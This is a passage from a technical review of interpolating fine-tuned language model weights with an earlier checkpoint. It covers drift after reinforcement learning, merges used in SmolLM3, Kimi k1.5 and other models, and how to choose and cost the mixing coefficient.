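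Accuracy and length changed most sharply between η = 0.6 and 0.7, so Lan and colleagues tested that range in steps of 0.01. For the larger pair, most of the improvement on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, improvement began only around 0.69. A coarse sweep could miss the best setting, and a setting that works on easier problems may be too low for harder ones.

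Lan and colleagues suggest that averaging approximates an earlier checkpoint from a training run that turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. On this view, the Thinking model had trained past the point where longer reasoning improved its accuracy, and averaging moves it back. The idea is close to the theory that a smaller η acts like a stronger penalty. However, Alibaba did not train the Thinking model from the Instruct model, and Lan and colleagues had no intermediate checkpoints to compare with their averages.

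Different parts of the network seem to affect reasoning differently. Wu and colleagues found that averaging only the first 12 of the smaller model's 36 layers, and keeping the rest from the Instruct model, lowered AIME accuracy to 42.5% and doubled answer length. Averaging only the last 24 layers gave 69.5% accuracy. *GRIP* (2026) therefore learns a separate mixing coefficient for each module from a reward, while both original models stay frozen. This adds a training stage, but a much lighter one than retraining the model.

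Averaging does not work equally well for all models. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments in which merging cut the length of answers from 7-billion-parameter models by almost half without losing accuracy. Models with 1.5 billion parameters struggled to learn long reasoning through merging, and with 14 and 32 billion parameters it was hard to balance accuracy and length. Yang, Qian and colleagues report in *ReasonAny* that adding reasoning to a specialised model by merging often damages both the reasoning and the model's specialised abilities.

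Changing the training objective may also shorten answers more effectively than merging. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which fine-tuning with a penalty on long answers produced more token-efficient models than merging did.

### How much drift there is to repair

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with β = 0 and a binary reward. They tested the models on general knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. When the two kinds of model scored the same on the new task, the GRPO models had kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while the supervised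 models had lost much more. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of earlier skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. These answers are already reasonably probable under the current policy, so each update tends to change behaviour only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written. To test this explanation, they trained models on the chemistry task using two more methods. One learned only from the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other learned from correct and incorrect answers written by other models and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results are evidence against a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, who credit learning from incorrect answers.

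KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting regardless of which method had produced the model. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones and lost some of its ability to recognise clothing. In the language models, R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well in the toy experiment, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. A small η guarantees that the weights stay close to θ₀, but the developer still has to measure what the model has forgotten.

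Off-policy training can also keep drift low. In the toy experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned teacher matched the teacher on both tasks. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend more on its final behaviour than on the training algorithm.

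If this holds for longer runs, interpolation has less drift to undo after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. But the reinforcement learning runs on language models made only one pass through their data, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is unknown at frontier scale. Their explanation also can't hold for all unpenalised reinforcement learning, because Ramé and colleagues saw 200 nats of drift in a run that was also on-policy. In that run, however, the reward model could keep rewarding changes after the answers were already good.

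Their theory also conflicts with that of Dang and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training on a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the perfect policy closest to π₀. In the example with three methods, that policy keeps A, B and C in their original proportions and has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. Dang and colleagues prove that training settles on one method, which gives 1.20 nats if the method is A and 2.30 if it is C. The first proof assumes that each update exactly fits the current policy's correct answers. The second applies to small updates from random samples, which is closer to how developers train.

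A model can keep its old skills and still lose variety in its answers on the new task. The usual KL divergence, from π to π₀, is not very sensitive to this loss, so a developer who interpolates after RLVR should measure pass@k as well as KL divergence and lost skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not interpolate their unpenalised models. None of these studies compares a sweep over η from an unpenalised reinforcement learning run with a sweep over β. *Self-Aligned Reward* only switches the penalty on or off, and the sweeps by Dang, Wu, Lan and their colleagues include no penalised runs.

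## Use in released models and the choice of coefficient

Some developers average a tuned model with an earlier one before releasing it, but most say little about how well this worked. The fullest account is Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which describes how the company built an open model with 3 billion parameters.

### SmolLM3

After pre-training SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens, the team extended its context (the amount of text it can handle at once) from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, which a technique called YaRN doubles when the model is in use. They then trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, fine-tuned it on example answers, and finally applied Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO.

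The model improved at mathematics, science, programming and chat, but its scores fell on RULER, a test of how well a model uses information in long texts. The team traced the drop mainly to the reasoning stage, which came before preference training. They also mention that the APO examples had at most 24,000 tokens.

To repair the damage, Hugging Face first averaged the APO checkpoints with each other, then averaged the result with a checkpoint that was good at long texts. The APO average had a weight of 0.9 (η = 0.9 in the notation used here) and the long-context checkpoint had a weight of 0.1. Hugging Face reports that these weights worked best and that the merged model recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

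The model card for Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* lists the base model's RULER scores as 76.35 at 32,000 tokens, 67.85 at 64,000 and 61.03 at 128,000. Its tables for the finished model include no long-context test, and the written account of the merge gives no score from just before it, so it is unclear how much long-context performance was lost and how much the merge recovered.

Preference training did not start from the long-context checkpoint. The team calls it a mid-training checkpoint. In the discussion *short sft config*, the user zhengwenzhen describes it as a long-context checkpoint with a short round of supervised fine-tuning added, which would put it on a side branch of the training process. The team's reply there doesn't settle the point.

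Interpolation had an advantage over a stronger KL penalty because the team could use an earlier checkpoint that still had its long-context skill. In APO, β limits movement away from the model at the start of preference training. That model had already lost some of the skill, so a larger β would at best have preserved what was left. A penalty during the reasoning stage might have prevented the loss, but testing this would have meant repeating 140 billion tokens of training.

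Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* includes the mid-training, SFT, averaged APO and long-context models, so other researchers could measure what the merge contributed. They could also test different values of the coefficient η without further training.

### Other merges with an earlier model

According to *Model Merging*, merging a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover lost skills is common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Its examples include restoring a language model's ability to follow instructions after fine-tuning on animal sounds or robotics.

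Arcee AI had the opposite problem to Hugging Face. *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* reports that extending the model's context lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 48.8%, and that averaging its weights with those of the pre-extension checkpoint brought the score back up to 59.1%. The experiment used an early checkpoint, which the company continued to train before the planned full release.

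Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *PRISM*. They trained Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, on about 27 billion tokens to improve its mathematics, programming and science. Its RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 59.09 to 6.46. They then averaged the weights at η = 0.85 and trained the merged model on long texts, which raised the score to 42.16, still well below the original. The extra training may account for much of that recovery.

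Merging also helped after LongPO, a preference-training method derived from DPO that already uses a reference model. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) reports forgetting after continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and LongPO. With merging, the team improved results on long documents without making the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

webAI's *TwIL-LM3*, a 3-billion-parameter model for formal logic built from SmolLM3, names WiSE-FT interpolation as one of its training steps. The model card lists it before reinforcement learning with GRPO, which suggests that webAI interpolated supervised checkpoints and then trained further, as Dang and colleagues did.

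### Gemma 3 and Kimi k1.5

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google used improved versions of WARP, WARM and BOND in the reinforcement learning phase for its Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. The report's description of this phase doesn't give a mixing coefficient or specify whether the improved WARP still interpolates towards the initial model. Post-training also included distillation from a larger model and a variety of reward functions, so Gemma 3's good results don't show how much the weight averaging helped.

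Moonshot AI used merging for a different purpose. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging a model that reasons at length with one that gives shorter answers, with equal weights, to get good answers from fewer tokens. The team compared the merged model with models from three training methods:

- fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight;
- DPO, with the shortest correct answer preferred over longer ones;
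- another phase of reinforcement learning, with a penalty on length and a lower limit on the number of tokens.

The model trained with reinforcement learning used tokens most efficiently, scoring 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens per answer. This is a rare comparison of merging and a training penalty by the developer of a released model, and the penalty did better. However, the penalty was on length, the same quantity the team wanted to reduce, and a KL penalty is a less direct way to protect a particular skill.

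*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on the e-commerce model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, says that companies often merge different training stages of the same model to reduce overfitting. The CompassMax team merged a general reasoning model with an e-commerce model and found that the weight given to the reasoning model made a large difference.

These reports show that merging can be useful in developing real products, and SmolLM3 shows that at least one team thought an interpolated model was good enough to release. They are much weaker evidence that interpolation is better than the alternatives, because developers seldom publish a controlled comparison or a full sweep of coefficients, and a team that tries interpolation and abandons it has little reason to write about it.

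### Why averaging checkpoints or sibling runs is different

Many reports of "model merging" describe averaging several checkpoints from the same run, or models from several runs with the same starting point. Neither is the same as interpolation with the initial model.

An ordinary average of fine-tuned models shrinks the accidental changes that differ between them but keeps the changes they share. If every run has learned the same exploit or lost the same skill, averaging any number of runs will not fix it. The first step of the SmolLM3 merge was an ordinary average, and only the second step mixed in weights from an earlier model.

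Developers use checkpoint averaging mainly to get a better model, or a better estimate of its quality, from an unfinished run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints during pre-training on 25 trillion tokens. This let the team estimate the model's quality without separate runs that lower the learning rate, and the final base model was also an average of checkpoints. The benefit depends on differences between the checkpoints. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues found in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* that it shrank sharply as the learning rate fell and the checkpoints became more alike.

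### How to choose η

Before sweeping the coefficient, a developer should test the saved checkpoints from each training stage to find where the model lost a skill. If the initial model still has the skill, interpolating with that model undoes only the latest stage. If the loss happened earlier, as with SmolLM3, the developer needs an older checkpoint and may lose more of the later improvements.

The developer then runs the sweep over η, including the initial and fine-tuned models. The tests should use data not used in training and measure both the improvement fine-tuning was meant to produce and the skills the model has to keep. It helps to set a minimum score for each skill in advance, then choose the η that gives the most improvement while meeting every minimum.

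For example, suppose the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons with a competitor and scores 58 on reading. At η = 0.8 it wins 59% and scores 66, and at η = 0.6 it wins 55% and scores 68. A developer who looks only at the win rate would choose the tuned model, but one who requires a reading score of at least 65 would choose η = 0.8 and accept a win rate one percentage point lower.

Sometimes no coefficient meets every minimum. *ACLArena* (2026) merged checkpoints with different specialities and found that giving one checkpoint more weight generally improved the merged model at that checkpoint's speciality but made it worse at the others. A merge that favoured search scored 44.5 on search tasks but averaged 29.53 over all tasks, while an equally weighted merge averaged 31.63. No weighting did well on everything. A developer who can't find a suitable coefficient could try a separate one for each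 part of the network, or train again.

The developer should also check each skill separately for a barrier, because the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues merged had a large one in instruction following but not in mathematics. Even if scores dip in the middle, a model near one end may still be good. Lan and colleagues found that most of an improvement can occur within a few hundredths of η, so a finer grid around the best value is worthwhile if scores change quickly there.

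Small differences in score between neighbouring coefficients may be due to chance. If nine models were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the highest score would overstate its model's quality by about 1.5 points on average. Testing all the models on the same questions makes their errors more alike and reduces this effect, but the developer should still confirm the final choice on new questions.

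The developer should check safety again at the chosen η, even if they considered it during the sweep. The check should include ordinary harmful requests, long conversations and prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. If the model fails, the developer should move η towards whichever of the two original models is safer.

The developer should repeat the tests after any further training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that models started from averaged checkpoints scored 0.60 points higher on RULER after their context was extended to 128,000 tokens, but such gains did not consistently last through later training. The paper suggests that long training or a large change of objective, as in supervised fine-tuning, may remove or even reverse them. These results come from averaging checkpoints from one run, but a merge with an earlier model could lose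 its benefit in the same way.

### Why the recommended values differ

The table lists values of η that researchers and developers have used or recommended. In some rows, the model at η = 0 is not the one fine-tuning started from.

| Source | η | Model at η = 0 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | 0.5 | Zero-shot CLIP | Accuracy on both ordinary and unfamiliar pictures |
| Lin and colleagues | Probably 0.8 | SFT model | High reward with less loss of older skills |
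| Ramé and colleagues | 0.3 | Start of the current round | Starting point for another round of training |
| Hu and colleagues | About 0.4 to 0.5 | Pre-trained base model | Accuracy and calibration on knowledge tests |
| *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* | 0.75 | Image model before reward training | Variety and realism |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.8 | Separately trained Instruct model | Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy |
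| *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* | 0.5 | Model with shorter answers | Fewer tokens per answer |
| Runwal and colleagues | 0.85 | Granite base model | Long-context skill, before further training |
| Hugging Face | 0.9 | Long-context checkpoint | Long-context skill in the released model |

The coefficients differ partly because η sets the proportion of the drift that is kept, not the amount. If KL divergence is roughly proportional to η, as it was in the WARP experiments, a developer who wants a drift of 10 nats needs η = 0.5 for a model that has drifted 20 nats and η = 0.1 for one that has drifted 100. A long run with a weak penalty will usually need a smaller η than a short run with a strong penalty.

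The best value of η also depends on how well the model at η = 0 can do the new task. Zero-shot CLIP was already good at classifying pictures, so Wortsman and colleagues could give it half the weight and still improve accuracy. SmolLM3's long-context checkpoint had no preference training, so giving it a large weight would probably have undone much of what the later stages had taught.

The value of 0.3 in WARP is low partly because another round of training follows and can regain the lost reward. A developer choosing a model for release has no later round. The best η can also change with the purpose, even for the same pair of models. Hu and colleagues' models kept getting better at following instructions as η rose above the values that were best for knowledge. The figures in the table are therefore useful for deciding which values to test more closely, but they can't replace a sweep.

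### Costs and requirements

If a training run takes T GPU-hours and evaluating one model takes E, testing k values of η takes T + kE. Testing n values of β takes n(T + E), because each value needs its own run. With T = 1,000 and E = 10, testing ten values of η takes 1,100 GPU-hours and testing five values of β takes 5,050. The developer can also combine the two controls by training once with a small β and then sweeping over η, which takes no more compute than the η sweep alone.

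Early stopping takes about as little compute as interpolation, since it requires one training run and an evaluation of each saved checkpoint. Ramé and colleagues say that developers typically use it to choose a point in the training run. A developer who already has the checkpoints should include them in the comparison with interpolated models.

Evaluating reasoning models can take a lot of computation. *ACLArena* samples 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems. At 17,000 tokens per answer, testing one model takes about 8 million tokens, and testing ten values of the coefficient takes about 80 million. Developers can save computation by running a less demanding test on all the models and the full set of tests on only the two or three best.

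Interpolation also requires the weights of both the initial and the fine-tuned model. Storing them is rarely a problem, since a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 GB at two bytes per weight and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140 GB. But a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service usually can't access either set of weights.

The two models must also have the same architecture, with every weight in the same position. If fine-tuning adds tokens to the vocabulary, the new rows have no counterparts in the initial model, so the developer must decide how to treat them. Removing layers or changing their width makes ordinary averaging impossible. Settings outside the weights matter too. When Hugging Face extended SmolLM3's context, it changed a constant that the model uses to represent token positions, so the weights from before and after the extension had adapted to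 different values. A KL penalty compares only the models' output probabilities, so it can use a reference model with a different architecture if both models use the same tokens.
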